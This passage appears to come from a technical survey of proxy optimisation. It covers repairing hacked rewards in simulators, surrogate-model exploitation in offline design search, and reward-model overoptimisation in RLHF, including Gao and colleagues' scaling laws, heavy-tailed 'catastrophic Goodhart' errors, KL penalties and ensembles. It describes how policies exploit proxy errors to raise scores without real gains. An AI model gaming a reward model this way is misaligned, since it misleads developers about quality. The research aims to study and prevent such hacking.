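In the traffic case, the person would see two runs and prefer the one in which a car merges to the one in which it blocks the ramp. The correction could match this preference by raising the reward for merging or lowering the reward for blocking. The method is biased towards lowering the reward for blocking, because reward hacking usually involves a proxy that gives too high a reward to something bad. It is also biased towards leaving the proxy unchanged wherever it already matches the person's preferences. The method weakens both biases as training continues, in case they are wrong.

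The researchers tested this in the traffic, insulin and pandemic simulators and in a small grid world. In all four, the repaired rewards led to policies that beat the reference policy. By the end, the method had matched or beaten every alternative they tried, including limits like those Laidlaw and colleagues proposed and rewards learned entirely from comparisons. In traffic, its lead over some alternatives was not statistically significant. The method relied much less on the reference policy than those limits do, and it still matched or beat the alternatives when the reference policy was a randomly initialised network. A bad reference run can still be useful if it gives the person something to compare with the blocked ramp.

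Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues also prove that once the trained policy stops changing, it is at least as good as the reference policy. The repaired reward is therefore not hackable under Laidlaw and colleagues' definition, with the reference policy as the base. It is also unhackable under Skalse and colleagues' definition, but only when comparing those two policies. This requirement is much weaker than agreement over all policies, so a learned reward can meet it. The proof assumes that people compare every relevant pair of runs and never make a mistake.

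In the experiments, a program rather than human judges generated the answers from the true reward, with some random errors, because collecting so many expert judgements would have cost too much. Real people might find it hard to compare two long courses of insulin treatment.

The method suits simulators better than real ramps because, as with the classifiers trained to disagree, the bad behaviour has to occur before anyone can correct it. A repaired reward is also still a proxy. New policies trained on the repaired rewards for longer than during the repairs continued to perform well in the traffic and pandemic simulations, but the insulin policies eventually got worse.

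## Models fitted to past designs and used to find new ones

Asking people to judge long courses of treatment is expensive, and so is measuring most physical designs. Somebody has to make and test a new protein to find out how well it binds to its target, so nobody can try millions of candidates. Engineers and chemists therefore fit a model to designs they have already measured, and use its predictions in place of new measurements. This *surrogate model* is a learned proxy for how well a design performs, and the measured designs are its past cases.

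Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Offline Model-Based Optimization*, describe the usual procedure:

1. Write each past design as a list of numbers, such as the lengths and angles of a robot's legs.
2. Train a neural network to predict the measured scores from these numbers, with as small an average squared error as possible.
3. Start from a past design, calculate which small change to its numbers would raise the predicted score fastest, and make that change.
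4. Repeat the third step many times and build the design that results.

This repeated climbing is gradient ascent, applied to a design's numbers instead of an image's pixels. A team that can measure new designs along the way can retrain the network on the results. In *offline optimisation*, the team has only the old data, because new measurements would be too slow, costly or dangerous. The team learns whether the search worked only at the end.

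### Climbing towards the model's mistakes

A search for designs with high predicted scores also favours designs that the model overrates. Training keeps the model's errors small near past designs, but not far from them.

Suppose past designs varied in one setting, A, but all had the same value of another setting, B, because moving B by one unit either way lowers the true score by 2. One more unit of A raises the true score by 1, and the model predicts this correctly. B never changes in the model's training data, and the model happens to predict that each one-unit increase in B raises the score by 3.

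Gradient ascent changes each setting in proportion to its predicted benefit, so a small step might increase A by 0.1 and B by 0.3. The predicted score rises by 0.1 × 1 + 0.3 × 3 = 1.0, but the true score changes by 0.1 × 1 − 0.3 × 2 = −0.5. If the model had predicted that B was harmful when it was beneficial, the search would have reduced B and done just as much harm.

*Conservative Objective Models for Effective Offline Model-Based Optimization* (Trabucco, Kumar and colleagues, 2021) points out that in many real problems, valid designs fill only a thin region of a high-dimensional space, so most directions lead out of that region. The same kind of search found the static that an image classifier labelled as a lion. When a search exploits a surrogate's errors in this way, Kim and colleagues call it *objective hacking*.

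### A predicted score of 0.43 and a true score of 0.34

Ma and Zhao (2026), in *When May a Model Replace the Experiment?*, measured the gap between prediction and result. The designs were 1,152 combinations of settings for a machine-learning program that makes predictions from clinical data on diabetes. They ran the program with every combination, so they knew the true score of each one.

They then fitted a simple linear surrogate using only combinations from the worse half. A design team trying to improve on all its past designs is in a similar position. A search that relied entirely on this surrogate chose a combination with a predicted score of 0.43 and a true score of 0.34. The best combination would have scored about 0.5.

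Checking the surrogate on random designs may not show whether it overrates the designs an optimiser would choose. In a similar problem, Ma and Zhao fitted two surrogates by the same method, and each overrated about a quarter of randomly chosen designs by more than a set tolerance. The researchers then repeatedly used each surrogate to select the highest-scoring of 1,000 candidates. One surrogate almost never overrated the selected design by more than the tolerance, while the other almost always did.

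### Robots, superconductors and DNA

Design-Bench is a widely used set of test problems for offline optimisation. *Rethinking Learnability in Offline Data-driven Optimization* (Qian, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compares 25 methods on five of its tasks. Each method receives a fixed set of past designs and proposes 128 new ones, and its score is the true score of the best new design. A score of 0 matches the worst design in a larger data set that the methods can't see, and 1 matches the best. The last column below gives the results of plain gradient ascent on an ordinary surrogate.

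| Task | What the designer chooses | Past designs | Best past score | Gradient ascent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant | 60 numbers for the body of an ant-like robot | 10,004 | 0.565 | 0.273 |
| D'Kitty | 56 numbers for the body of a four-legged robot | 10,004 | 0.884 | 0.853 |
| Superconductor | 86 numbers describing a material | 17,014 | 0.400 | 0.510 |
| TF-Bind-8 | 8 letters of DNA | 32,898 | 0.439 | 0.969 |
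| TF-Bind-10 | 10 letters of DNA | 50,000 | 0.467 | 0.646 |

For the ant-like robot, the best of 128 new designs scored less than half as much as a design the team already had. But for superconductors and DNA, the same naive method improved on every past design.

The size of the option set probably explains part of this. There are only 4^8 = 65,536 DNA sequences of eight letters, and the surrogate has seen half of them, so no search can get far from the data. Each robot design has 60 adjustable numbers, so 10,004 robots cover almost none of the space.

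Searching beyond the data can find excellent robot designs as well as terrible ones. CMA-ES, an evolutionary algorithm that also searched an ordinary surrogate, averaged 1.712 on the ant task, far above the best design in the hidden data set. But its scores varied enormously from run to run, and on D'Kitty it averaged only 0.725, worse than gradient ascent.

### Easy to learn, easy to optimise and impossible to combine

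A better learning method can't always solve this problem. Balkanski, Rubinstein and Singer proved this in *The Limitations of Optimization from Samples* (2015) for a standard problem, *maximum coverage*. For example, an advertiser has to choose *k* web pages out of *n* to reach as many people as possible, and someone who visits several of the chosen pages counts only once.

This is easy to optimise if the advertiser can look up the reach of any set of pages. A greedy method, which keeps adding whichever page brings in the most new people, always achieves at least about 63 per cent of the best possible reach. (The exact fraction is 1 − 1/*e*.)

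It is also easy to learn. Suppose the advertiser sees only random sets of pages and the reach of each set. From these samples, a learner can predict the reach of nearly all further sets from the same source, to within any chosen percentage. The number of samples needed is polynomial, which means it grows like a fixed power of *n*, such as *n*³, rather than exponentially.

Choosing the best *k* pages from such samples alone is called *optimisation from samples*. Balkanski and colleagues proved that no algorithm can guarantee any fixed fraction of the best reach from polynomially many samples, even with unlimited computing time. This holds whatever distribution the samples come from. As *n* grows, the best possible guarantee falls towards zero at least as fast as 2^(−*c*√log *n*) for some constant *c*.

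Their proof constructs a problem in which the samples almost never contain the information that determines the best choice. In round numbers, with 10 billion pages and a budget of 10,000, it works like this:

1. Put a million of the pages at random into 100 groups of 10,000 each.
2. Secretly make one group good and the rest bad. Pages in the good group have mostly separate audiences, so the whole group reaches a huge number of people. Pages in a bad group have heavily overlapping audiences, so any 10,000 bad pages reach at most about a hundredth as many.
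3. Arrange the overlaps so that a handful of pages from a bad group reaches exactly as many people as a handful from the good group. The difference appears only when many pages come from the same group.
4. Give each of the remaining pages, almost 10 billion of them, a random millionth of the entire audience. The budget of 10,000 such pages reaches about 1 per cent of people, but tens of millions of them reach practically everyone.

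A sample of up to about a million pages contains too few pages from any one group to tell a good group from a bad one. A much larger sample reaches everyone through the remaining pages, so its reach is also the same whichever group is good. No sampling scheme chosen in advance avoids this, because the groups are random and a set is very unlikely to contain many pages from the same group.

The advertiser can predict the reach of nearly every new sample and may be able to work out all 100 groups from the data, but cannot tell which group is good. Picking one group at random gives a 1 per cent chance of choosing the good one. Taking 100 pages from every group captures about 1 per cent of the good group. No strategy achieves more than a few per cent of the best reach on average.

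Qian and colleagues describe two similar results for minimisation, both by Balkanski and Singer. The first concerns *submodular* functions, which have diminishing returns, as the advertiser's reach does. The second concerns *convex* functions, which are bowl-shaped, so following the slope down leads to the minimum. Both kinds are easy to minimise with full access to the function, and Balkanski and Singer constructed learnable families of each. But for functions with values between 0 and 1, no algorithm using polynomially many samples can guarantee a result within much less than 1/2 of the minimum. As with coverage, the samples reveal most of a hidden partition but not the part that determines the minimum.

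### Problems that samples can solve

These worst-case results prove that there are coverage problems on which every algorithm fails, but not that practical problems are among them. The problems in the proofs are constructed so that good and bad parts look identical in small numbers, and nobody has arranged a real protein or wing that way.

Balkanski and colleagues also identified problems that a designer can solve from samples. If a set's value is the sum of its items' values and the samples include items independently, the designer can estimate each item's value by subtracting the average value of samples without it from the average value of samples with it, and then pick a nearly optimal set. If a set is worth only as much as its best item, samples are enough to find an optimal choice, although they are not enough to learn the value function everywhere.

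Richer data can also help. Qian and colleagues mention a version of maximum coverage in which each sample shows which people the pages reached, not just how many. Under certain assumptions about the samples, an algorithm can then guarantee a constant fraction of the best possible reach.

The theorem also sets a high standard for success, because it compares the algorithm's choice with the best possible choice. A company may be satisfied with any design better than its current product. It can match that product by picking the best design in the data, and the theorem does not rule out improving on it.

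### Accuracy along the search path

In ordinary learning theory, the goal is a model that is accurate on typical cases. A surrogate model that was accurate everywhere would be enough for optimisation, but this is rarely achievable. Qian and colleagues propose a condition in between, called *algorithm-dependent learnability*. It requires the surrogate to be accurate, with high probability, on every option the optimiser evaluates while searching it, but allows it to be wrong about all other options.

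They prove that this is enough in three settings. The first covers problems like the advertiser's, when the greedy method does the searching. The guarantee depends on the size of the surrogate's errors and on the number of items to choose. Their formula gives these guaranteed shares of the best possible value:

| Items to choose | No error | Errors up to 1% | Errors up to 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 65% | 59% | 30% |
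| 100 | 63% | 31% | 4% |

Small errors become serious in a long search because each step builds on earlier steps. The greedy method also evaluates options that it rejects, so the surrogate has to be accurate for many bad options as well as the good ones.

The second setting is a search that adds or removes one item at a time, used on submodular functions where adding an item can reduce the value. The third is gradient descent on a convex function, which needs accurate slopes instead of accurate values. If every slope along the path is accurate to within *ζ*, a long search ends within about *ζ* × *D* of the minimum, where *D* is the greatest distance between two points in the search space.

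*Learning While Searching* (2026) tested a search that measures one new design at each step and updates its surrogate to match. Correcting the predicted value for a single design did not reliably correct the slope around it. When the search also retrained the surrogate on the accumulated measurements, the slope pointed towards lower true error on 92 per cent of checks in one task and 79 per cent in another. Without this retraining, the final error was 442 times higher on one benchmark and 116 times higher on another.

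The positive result is consistent with the impossibility theorem because the new condition fails in the advertiser's problem. There, the search eventually has to evaluate many pages from the same group, and the samples contain no information about how such a set will perform. In general, a designer can't check the condition from old data, because that requires the true scores of designs that only the search will reach.

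Qian and colleagues' practical method tries to predict where a search would go. It links past designs into paths that start from a poor design and move through similar ones towards higher scores. The method chooses each step partly by a surrogate's slope, which gets less weight where several surrogates disagree. A diffusion model, the kind of network used to generate images, then learns these paths and extends them towards scores higher than any in the data.

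The method had the best average rank, 3.1 out of 25, across the five Design-Bench tasks. It also beat the best past design on all five, scoring 0.958 on the ant task. The researchers say their theory only motivates the method, since nothing guarantees that the constructed paths satisfy the condition.

### Lowering the scores that a search would exploit

Trabucco and colleagues' *conservative objective models* take a more direct approach. They use the search itself to find designs that the surrogate probably overrates, and train the surrogate to score them lower:

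1. Start from past designs and run 50 steps of gradient ascent on the current surrogate.
2. Adjust the surrogate to lower its predictions for the designs this search found, raise its predictions for the past designs, and keep fitting the measured scores.
3. Repeat both steps throughout training, so that each new search looks for whatever errors remain.
4. When training is finished, start from the best past design, run 50 steps of gradient ascent and propose the result.

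The second step minimises

½ × (average squared error on past designs) + *α* × (average prediction for found designs − average prediction for past designs)

where *α* sets how conservative the surrogate is. Raising the predictions for past designs prevents the surrogate from underestimating everything. The final search is no longer than the training searches, which keeps it in the region where the surrogate has learned to be cautious. Under some simplifying assumptions, the researchers prove that if *α* is large enough, the surrogate does not on average overrate the designs that such a search finds.

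In the original tests on seven Design-Bench tasks, only this method beat the best past design on every task. It has since fallen behind newer methods, with an average rank of 10.3 in Qian and colleagues' comparison. It still scored 0.916 on the ant task, where plain gradient ascent scored 0.273.

The algorithm lowers high predictions away from the data without measuring those designs, so it marks down real improvements along with the mistakes. This may be why it scored only 0.460 on superconductors, compared with 0.510 for plain gradient ascent. If *α* is too small, the surrogate still overrates designs unlike those in the data, and if it is too large, the search can't leave the data at all. A penalty for departing from a base policy, like the one used in the traffic simulator, involves the same trade-off.

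### Good designs beyond the data

When all the past designs are poor, staying close to the data limits how good new designs can be. Design-Bench deliberately creates this situation by giving each method mostly low-scoring designs. On TF-Bind-8, a method that only chose designs from its data could score at most 0.439, less than half the score of plain gradient ascent.

In *On the Learnability of Offline Model-Based Optimization*, Lyu, Tan and colleagues (2026) prove an upper limit on how often a surrogate ranks a nearly optimal design below a clearly worse one. The limit rises with the average distance between the nearly optimal designs and the data. They conclude that some problems are beyond any offline method, but an upper limit can't establish this, because the actual error might be much smaller. Their experiment gives some support to the link between distance and error. Surrogates trained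 on the worst 60 per cent of points from a simple mathematical function made ranking errors more often further from the data.

They also argue that surrogates should learn to rank designs rather than predict their scores. A surrogate that doubles every score makes large errors but still picks the best design. Ma and Zhao prove that a surrogate's choice is within a given margin of the best design in every possible pool if and only if the surrogate never reverses the order of two designs whose true values differ by more than that margin. Lyu and colleagues' ranking method had the best average rank among the seven methods they compared on Design-Bench. However, a surrogate that ranks past designs perfectly can still misrank new ones.

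*Neural networks to learn protein sequence–function relationships from deep mutational scanning data* describes how researchers used neural networks to design five new versions of GB1, part of a bacterial protein that binds to antibodies. According to *Neural network extrapolation to distant regions of the protein fitness landscape*, they trained the networks on versions with two mutations. The five designs were progressively further from this data. The closest one dissolved normally, but the more distant ones were insoluble.

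A search that stays near the data can give reliable results. In *Physics-Structured Surrogate Modeling and Conformal Robust Multipoint Optimization for Glider Wing Design*, Fath Lipaei, Ghaemi and Sabzikari (2025) fitted a surrogate to 150,000 simulated wings and flight conditions. They used it to search 16,384 new wing shapes and rejected any that were too different from the training examples. They required the chosen wings to meet the design limits after allowing for the surrogate's likely errors. They then simulated 20 of the best wings at three speeds each.

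The surrogate's average error was 0.0228 on these 60 simulations and 0.0223 on ordinary test cases, so the search caused almost no loss of accuracy. On a separate set of deliberately unusual cases, its error was 0.0595. The problem was favourable because only six numbers described each wing and there was a great deal of data. The simulator is itself a simplified model of airflow, so a wing that scored well because of the simulator's errors would pass this check.

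A team that can make some new measurements can let the surrogate suggest designs, even ones far from the data, and base its final choice only on measurements. In Ma and Zhao's diabetes problem, this method reached a target quality in 94 measurements when the surrogate was trained on representative data, compared with 204 for random search. When the surrogate was trained on the worse half, the method was less efficient than random search for most of the experiment, but the reported score was still a measured one, so the surrogate's errors could not distort it.

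Measurements can also test whether a surrogate is safe to use in a search. Ma and Zhao recommend repeatedly drawing a pool of candidates and measuring only the one the surrogate scores highest. About 300 of these measurements can establish that the surrogate badly overestimates its top-scoring candidate less than 1 per cent of the time. To give the same assurance for pools of 100, a test on random designs would have to show that the surrogate badly overestimates at most one design in 10,000. The team has to repeat the test whenever it retrains the surrogate or starts searching a different kind of design.

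## Reward models fitted to human preferences

Collecting a human judgement for every answer a chatbot writes in training would cost too much, so developers fit a *reward model* to a limited number of judgements. This is a neural network that predicts which answers people will prefer, and its scores are a learned proxy for their approval.

Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, describe the usual way to fit one. A person sees a prompt with two answers and picks the better one. The network gives each answer a score, and the Bradley–Terry formula turns the two scores into a prediction:

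probability that the person prefers A to B = 1 / (1 + e^−(score of A − score of B))

If answers A and B have equal scores, the predicted chance that people prefer A is 50 per cent. It rises to 73 per cent if A leads by 1 point and 95 per cent if A leads by 3. Training adjusts the network to maximise the predicted probability of the choices people made. Because these predictions depend only on the difference between scores, the network learns how answers to the same prompt compare, but not how good any of them is on an absolute scale.

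Developers can use the scores for best-of-n selection, so that the user gets the highest-scoring of *n* answers, or for training. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), training changes the chatbot itself so that high-scoring answers become more likely. Developers usually subtract a penalty for moving away from the original chatbot, so that training maximises

average score − λ × KL divergence from the original chatbot

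where λ sets the strength of the penalty.

### How far a search has moved

The KL divergence is the average, over the answers the new chatbot gives, of the natural logarithm of how many times more likely each answer has become than it was originally. It is measured in *nats*. If a chatbot now gives only the answers that used to make up its best tenth, in their old proportions, each has become ten times as likely, so the divergence is log 10, or about 2.3 nats.

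For best-of-n selection there is a formula:

KL = log *n* − (*n* − 1)/*n*

With *n* = 1,000, this is 6.91 − 0.999, or about 5.9 nats. The formula comes from ranking the original chatbot's answers by score, with *u* as an answer's position, from 0 for the worst to 1 for the best. An answer at position *u* wins only if the other *n* − 1 answers all rank below it, so selection makes it *n* × *u*^(*n*−1) times as likely as before. Among winners, log *u* averages −1/*n*, so the logarithm of this ratio averages log *n* − (*n* − 1)/*n*. The formula is exact if no two answers tie, and otherwise an upper bound.

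Best-of-*n* selection stays fairly close to the original chatbot even when *n* is very large, because its distance from the chatbot grows roughly with the logarithm of *n*. Drawing ten times as many answers adds only about 2.3 nats.

### A gold model in place of people

In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton of OpenAI made the first systematic measurement of what happens as optimisation against a reward model increases. Asking people to judge answers at every stage would have been too expensive, so they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters, which they called the *gold* model, in place of people. They trained smaller proxy models, with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters, on 90,000 of the gold model's comparisons between pairs of answers. They then optimised a chatbot's answers against each proxy and tracked the gold score.

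The gold score rose at first and later fell, while the proxy score kept rising. Writing *d* for the square root of the KL divergence, these curves fitted the gold score well:

- best-of-n selection: gold score = *d* × (α − β*d*)
- reinforcement learning: gold score = *d* × (α − β log *d*)

Here α describes how fast the answers improve at first, and β describes how strongly the proxy's errors reduce that improvement. Their values differ between the two methods. The best-of-n curve peaks at *d* = α/2β and returns to its starting level at twice that distance, or four times the peak's KL divergence. The reinforcement learning curve falls more slowly after its peak and returns to its starting level at about 7.4 times the peak's KL divergence.

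Suppose α is 1 and β is 0.2 for best-of-n selection. The gold score then peaks at 6.25 nats, with a gain of 1.25 standard deviations. Reaching that peak takes about 1,400 answers per prompt. The gain falls to zero at 25 nats, which would take about 200 billion answers per prompt.

The researchers chose the best-of-n curve after drawing up to 1,000 answers per prompt. The curve then predicted the results for up to 60,000 answers, a KL divergence of about 10 nats. The curve for reinforcement learning is wrong near the start, where its slope is infinite.

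Larger proxies did better. As their size increased, β fell smoothly, while α hardly changed for reinforcement learning. More data also helped, but only above about 2,000 comparisons. Below that, proxies of every size predicted the gold model's choices little better than chance. Training on 8,000 different comparisons helped, but training four times on the same 2,000 did not. A larger chatbot gained less from optimisation because its answers were better to begin with, but its gold score peaked at almost the same divergence as the smaller one's.

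The paper also shows how the winning answer to one riddle, "What is full of holes but still holds water?", changed as the search drew more answers. The proxy had 12 million parameters.

| Answers drawn | Winning answer | Proxy score | Gold score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | A sponge | 0.23 | 0.48 |
| 30 | Something for stirring or moving liquid | 0.65 | −0.15 |
| 100 to 1,000 | A tornado | 0.90 | −0.34 |
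| 3,000 to 10,000 | A bore hole | 0.90 | 0.27 |
| 30,000 | A pothole | 0.95 | 0.55 |

The usual answer is a sponge, which the search found early and then discarded. But the gold model also scored the pothole above the sponge. The gold model is a reward model with errors of its own, so these experiments measure the gap between a proxy and its labels, but not any further gap between the labels and what people want.

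### Later measurements

Best-of-n selection both improves and worsens answers at much lower KL divergence than reinforcement learning does. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues, 2026) explains part of this. It derives the highest average score that any method could reach at a given divergence, and shows how to estimate that limit from the original chatbot's answers alone. Best-of-n selection came close to the limit on a safety task and a summarisation task, while three common training methods fell well short. But reaching the upper end of the range took almost 10,000 answers per prompt, which is impractical in everyday use.

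Divergence is therefore a poor measure for comparing how strongly different methods optimise a proxy. When Gao and colleagues plotted gold score against proxy score instead, the two methods looked much more alike, and reinforcement learning reached a higher peak gold score.

Some newer methods train the chatbot directly on human comparisons, without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the reinforcement learning curve also fits these methods, with another language model judging the answers. A survey, *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), describes the rise and fall as remarkably consistent across training methods and model sizes.

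Gao and colleagues had found no clean law for the amount of data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, propose one. In their theory, the true values of possible answers are independent and normally distributed, with standard deviation σ. Comparisons reveal nothing about answers that nobody has compared, so the best a developer can do is pick the best answer among those in the data. The highest of *m* normal draws is roughly σ√(2 log *m*) above average. With *M* comparisons, of which a share *p* of the answers suit any given prompt, and a divergence of *K* nats, the improvement is at most

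σ × √(2 × min{*K*, log(1 + 2*pM*)})

The smaller of the divergence *K* and the logarithm sets the ceiling. Once *K* passes the logarithm, further divergence can't raise the ceiling and may do harm. A developer who collects ten times as much data should therefore allow about 2.3 more nats of divergence. Returns from data diminish severely. If 1,000 suitable answers set the ceiling, doubling the ceiling would take about a trillion answers.

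The researchers tested this with a gold model of 70 billion parameters, proxies of up to 4 billion parameters, and between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. The peak gold score closely followed the square root of log *M*, even when random noise changed a third of the labels. For the smallest proxy, log *M* without the square root fitted almost as well, so the exact formula is less certain than the finding of diminishing returns.

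In the theory, the proxy scores every answer at its expected true value given the data, so searching harder eventually stops improving the answers but never makes them worse. Real networks depart from this by overrating some answers unlike any in the data, just as surrogate models overrate some designs.

### Why rare large errors matter

Ordinary noise can't explain the fall in gold score, because it only makes high proxy scores overstate true value. If true values and independent errors are both normally distributed, and the errors have half the variance of the true values, true value still rises by an average of two thirds of a point for each extra point of proxy score.

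Rare but very large errors can do more damage. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, prove that a KL penalty may offer no protection against them. Suppose that the probability of an error above *t* is *t*^−*a*, where *a* is greater than 1. This is a heavy tail. A new policy raises the total probability of these answers to *t*^−½ and leaves everything else in its old proportions. Then:

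1. The average score rises by at least about *t*^−½ × *t* = *t*^½, which grows without limit as *t* increases.
2. The affected answers become *t*^(*a*−½) times as likely. The KL cost is about *t*^−½ × log *t*^(*a*−½) = (*a* − ½) × *t*^−½ × log *t*.
3. As *t* increases, *t*^−½ shrinks faster than log *t* grows, so the cost goes to zero.

If the error instead has an exponential tail, so that the probability of an error above *t* is e^−*t*, the same change makes the affected answers about e^*t* times as likely. The logarithm of this is *t*, so the penalty is about *t*^−½ × *t* = *t*^½, the same as the gain. The table compares the two cases, with *a* = 3 for the heavy tail.

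| Error, *t* | New probability | Gain in average score | KL cost, heavy tail | KL cost, exponential tail |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10% | at least 10 | 1.06 | 9.7 |
| 10,000 | 1% | at least 100 | 0.22 | 99.9 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.1% | at least 1,000 | 0.03 | 1,000 |

When the reward model's scores have a heavy tail, a policy can earn a very high average score while behaving almost exactly like the original chatbot. If the true value has a light tail, such a small change in behaviour can hardly affect its average, so users gain almost nothing from the higher score.

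The theorem proves that such policies exist, but not that training finds them. Kwa and colleagues think it more likely that ordinary training with a weak penalty would increase both the score and the divergence. A developer can also rule out the problem by capping the score. This is harmless if huge scores are always errors, but capped rewards would give a stock-trading agent no incentive to seek very large gains or avoid very large losses.

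Researchers tested two open reward models, the larger with 7 billion parameters, and both looked light-tailed. Scores for 16,000 chatbot answers were roughly normally distributed, but the larger model's scores for random strings of text were harder to classify. The researchers also searched for strings with unusually high scores. A chatbot that gave the highest-scoring string they found 1 per cent of the time would diverge from its original output distribution by 13.35 nats, which is enough for best-of-n selection from more than a million answers, and would raise its average score by less than 0.03.

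Light-tailed scores suggest light-tailed errors but don't prove them, and the search covered only a tiny part of the more than 10^2000 possible strings. *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (2026) also reports that scores from common open reward models look roughly light-tailed on familiar prompts. That paper had to make the rewards heavy-tailed artificially to test its remedy, a different measure of divergence.

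### Weak and strong Goodhart

El-Mhamdi and Hoang's distinction between useless and harmful optimisation shows what the tails do under a simpler kind of search, which keeps only the options above some proxy score and then raises the threshold. El-Mhamdi and Hoang found these results for errors that are independent of the true value:

| True value | Error | Effect of raising the threshold |
|---|---|---|
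| Bounded | Exponential tail | True value levels off (weak Goodhart) |
| Normal | Normal | True value keeps rising |
| Bounded | Power-law tail | True value rises, then falls back to the average of all options (strong Goodhart) |
| Power-law tail | Lighter power-law tail | Proxy becomes an excellent guide |

Suppose the threshold is 10. An option worth 1 needs an error above 9 to pass, and an option worth 0 needs an error above 10. If the errors are exponential, both options exceed the error they need by the same amount on average, so among those that pass, the proxy score is unrelated to true value. If the errors follow a power law, the average excess is proportional to the error needed, so the worthless option tends to overshoot by more, and the highest scores tend to go to the worst options.

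A strong correlation between proxy and goal gives little protection against heavy-tailed errors. By El-Mhamdi and Hoang's rule of thumb, selecting more strictly than about the top half can be counterproductive when the correlation is 0.9. At 0.99, the limit is the top 14 per cent. Selecting the top 1 per cent safely requires a correlation of 0.99995.

### Errors that depend on quality

If reward models have light tails, something else must have made Gao and colleagues' gold scores fall. Kwa and colleagues suggest that the errors depend on the true value, but OpenAI's models may also have had heavier tails than the open ones.

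In one example, true values follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The proxy is exact for any answer worth more than 1 or less than −1. For the mediocre answers in between, it adds normal noise with a standard deviation of 2. The noise is light-tailed and averages zero at every level of quality. But only about one answer in a billion is truly worth more than 6, while more than one in a thousand is a mediocre answer with a proxy score above 6. A search for very high scores therefore finds almost only mediocre answers, and their average true value returns to zero.

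Selecting options by their proxy scores can produce results much worse than average. El-Mhamdi and Hoang constructed a case in which the proxy's error has the same mean and variance at every level of true quality but a heavier tail for worse options. As the score required for selection rises, the average true value of the selected options falls without limit.

In *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025) studied how dependence between the true value and the error changes the effect of optimising a proxy. When the two are jointly normal and the true value has the larger variance, dependence changes only how fast the true value rises with the proxy score. For example, if the true value has variance 1 and the error has variance 0.25, each extra point of proxy score at high thresholds brings 0.8 points of true value when the two are independent. It brings 0.71 points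 if their covariance is 0.25, because part of the score comes from errors that favour good options, and 1.0 if their covariance is −0.25. The correlation between proxy score and true value among the selected options still fades to zero, but the true value keeps rising, so the researchers call this case benign.

When a heavy-tailed error depends on the true value, a lighter tail can make the result of optimisation worse. In the researchers' example, large errors are most common for options worth close to nothing, so the average true value of the selected options falls towards its minimum as the selection threshold rises. It falls faster when the error's tail is lighter, because large errors are then more concentrated among nearly worthless options. Raising the threshold tenfold divides the average by about 100 if the density of the error falls as *x*^−3, and by about 10,000 if it falls as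 *x*^−5. The researchers chose this dependence for convenience, and it may not resemble a real reward model's, but the example shows that measuring the tail alone can't establish that a proxy is safe to optimise.

### KL penalties and early stopping

A KL penalty limits how far training moves a chatbot from its original behaviour, but does not correct errors in the reward model's scores. If training optimises the score and penalty together exactly, it multiplies the original probability of each answer by e^(score/λ), where λ is the weight of the penalty, and rescales so that the total is 1. Suppose the reward model overrates one answer by 2 points. Its probability relative to correctly scored answers is then too high by a factor of e^(2/λ), which is about 7.4 when λ is 1, 55 when λ is 0.5, and 485 million when λ is 0.1. Monteiro Paes and colleagues likewise find that the loss from a flawed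 reward model grows exponentially with the size of the error and with 1/λ.

In Gao and colleagues' experiments, the penalty worked no better than stopping early. At a given distance from the original chatbot, the gold score was the same with or without the penalty, but the proxy score was higher with it, so the proxy overstated the improvement more. Gao and colleagues warn that this result may be sensitive to the training settings. A chi-squared penalty on whole situations did better in the traffic and insulin simulators, but they did not test one.

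A penalty strong enough to prevent any decline can also limit improvement. In *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023) repeated the experiment with open models and deliberately mislabelled a quarter of the comparisons, because human raters often disagree about that much. With a single reward model, they needed a penalty of 0.2 to eliminate the decline, and this also removed much of the improvement.

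Early stopping requires the developer to know when answers have begun to get worse. The proxy score can't show this, and a second reward model may not either. Eisenstein and colleagues evaluated their chatbots with a much larger reward model trained on the same human comparisons, and with a general language model not trained on those comparisons. They found more cases in which further training made answers worse when they used the general model. The larger reward model had probably learned some of the same errors as the smaller ones used in training.

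### Ensembles of reward models

If different reward models make different mistakes, a developer can train several and distrust any answer on which they disagree. Coste and colleagues trained five on the same data, varying only the random starting values and the order of the examples. They tried taking the average score, the lowest score, and the average minus a multiple of the variance. Suppose two answers receive these scores:

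| Answer | Five scores | Average | Lowest | Average minus half the variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good | 1.3 from each model | 1.3 | 1.3 | 1.3 |
| Bad, and overrated by one model | 0.9, 1.0, 1.1, 1.2, 4.0 | 1.64 | 0.9 | 0.94 |

The average still selects the bad answer, because one wild score can outweigh four sensible ones. The other two rules select the good answer.

In best-of-n selection with up to 12,500 answers, the two cautious rules prevented any decline in the gold score. Ensembles raised the final gold score over single models by up to about 30 per cent with clean labels and up to about 75 per cent with noisy ones. Averaging alone did not prevent a decline when the labels were noisy. In reinforcement learning, the two cautious rules reduced the decline but needed a small KL penalty to eliminate it. A penalty of 0.01 was enough, a twentieth of what a single model required, and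 it reduced performance by almost nothing. Ensembles can add only modest computation. *Scalable Ensembling For Mitigating Reward Overoptimisation* (2024) gave one network three output heads and got gold scores similar to those from three separate reward models.

Coste and colleagues concluded that ensembles can effectively counter the problem, but they used labels from a gold model. Eisenstein and colleagues used human comparisons and were less optimistic. They trained 25 reward models for each task, all almost equally accurate on ordinary test data. But given 16 answers to score, two models with separate *pretraining* (the initial training on general text) gave the highest score to different answers more than half the time.

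This variety made ensembles more useful. In summarising online posts, the researchers used best-of-n selection and counted how often the selected summary beat one from the original model.

| Reward model used for selection | Wins against the original model |
|---|---|
| Single model | 85.3% |
| Five models with the same pretraining | 87.3% |
| Five models with separate pretraining | 90% |

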